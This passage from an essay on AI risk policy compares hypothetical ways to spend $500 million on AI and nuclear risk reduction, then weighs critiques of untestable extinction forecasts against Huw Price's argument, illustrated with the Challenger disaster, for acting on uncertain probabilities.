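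Here are four hypothetical ways to spend $500 million, with the percentage-point reduction in each risk. No disaster counts under both headings, so the reductions can be added.

| Use of the money | AI risk | Nuclear risk | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on controlling AI | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Secure crisis lines between nuclear powers | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| An agreement that calms the AI race | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
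| Sabotage of rival AI projects | 0.5 | −0.8 | −0.3 |

The agreement is the best use of the money, but an AI agency and a nuclear agency that each considered only the risk it handles would both reject it. The AI agency would choose research, and the nuclear agency would choose crisis lines. The AI agency would also rate sabotage nearly as highly as research, even though sabotage makes the world more dangerous by raising the risk of nuclear war.

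People who set real budgets rarely have numbers like these. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen leave estimating the likelihood of the various links between AI and other dangers to future work. Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which even spending on safety sometimes raises the total risk, because it encourages competitors to release less mature systems sooner.

### Odds that nobody can test

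Comparisons of AI with nuclear war often rely on a percentage for their authority. Critics such as Heidy Khlaaf object that nobody can verify or refute a forecast of an AI disaster. They are right about a single event, because humanity's survival to 2100 would be about as consistent with a 3% chance of extinction as with a 0.38% chance.

Forecasters can reply that a person's other predictions are testable. Someone who gives a 1% chance to each of 200 separate events should see about two of them happen, and if 20 happen, that person's small probabilities deserve little trust. Forecasters can also score predictions about earlier steps toward a long-run danger, such as what AI systems will be able to do by a certain year. These tests answer part of the objection, but the 2025 scoring of the tournament found almost no link between accuracy on such questions and views about 2100.

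Huw Price, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge, argues more practically that when a decision can't wait, doing nothing is also a choice, and people have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities. He compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure no more than once in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the risk at about one in 100. Neither figure came from a large set of past launches, but the engineers' judgement was still worth having. Managers overruled a warning from the company that supplied the faulty seals.

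The example is helpful but favourable to Price's case, as he partly admits. The engineers who gave the warning had designed the part that failed and knew how cold weather affected it, while nobody has comparable knowledge of a superintelligence.

Price's principle is that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people take it seriously. As a crude guide, he suggests the safety of commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in ten million flights. The superforecasters' 0.38% chance of extinction from AI is 38,000 times as high. A risk per flight is not the same as a risk per century, but even if the superforecasters had overestimated the danger a thousandfold, the risk would still be above Price's limit.

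A familiar objection is that anyone could then demand action by describing a terrible enough disaster, however far-fetched. Price answers that the odds people give for AI are far from tiny. That will not persuade critics who think the experts' numbers have no basis, but they would still have to explain why they are confident that the real chance is below one in ten million.

The principle is also less useful for ranking risks than for deciding whether to act on them. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics meet the same low threshold for action as AI, by a wide margin on any of the panels' figures. An official can therefore cite very uncertain odds as a reason to fund AI safety, but would need much more reliable estimates to justify taking the money from vaccines.
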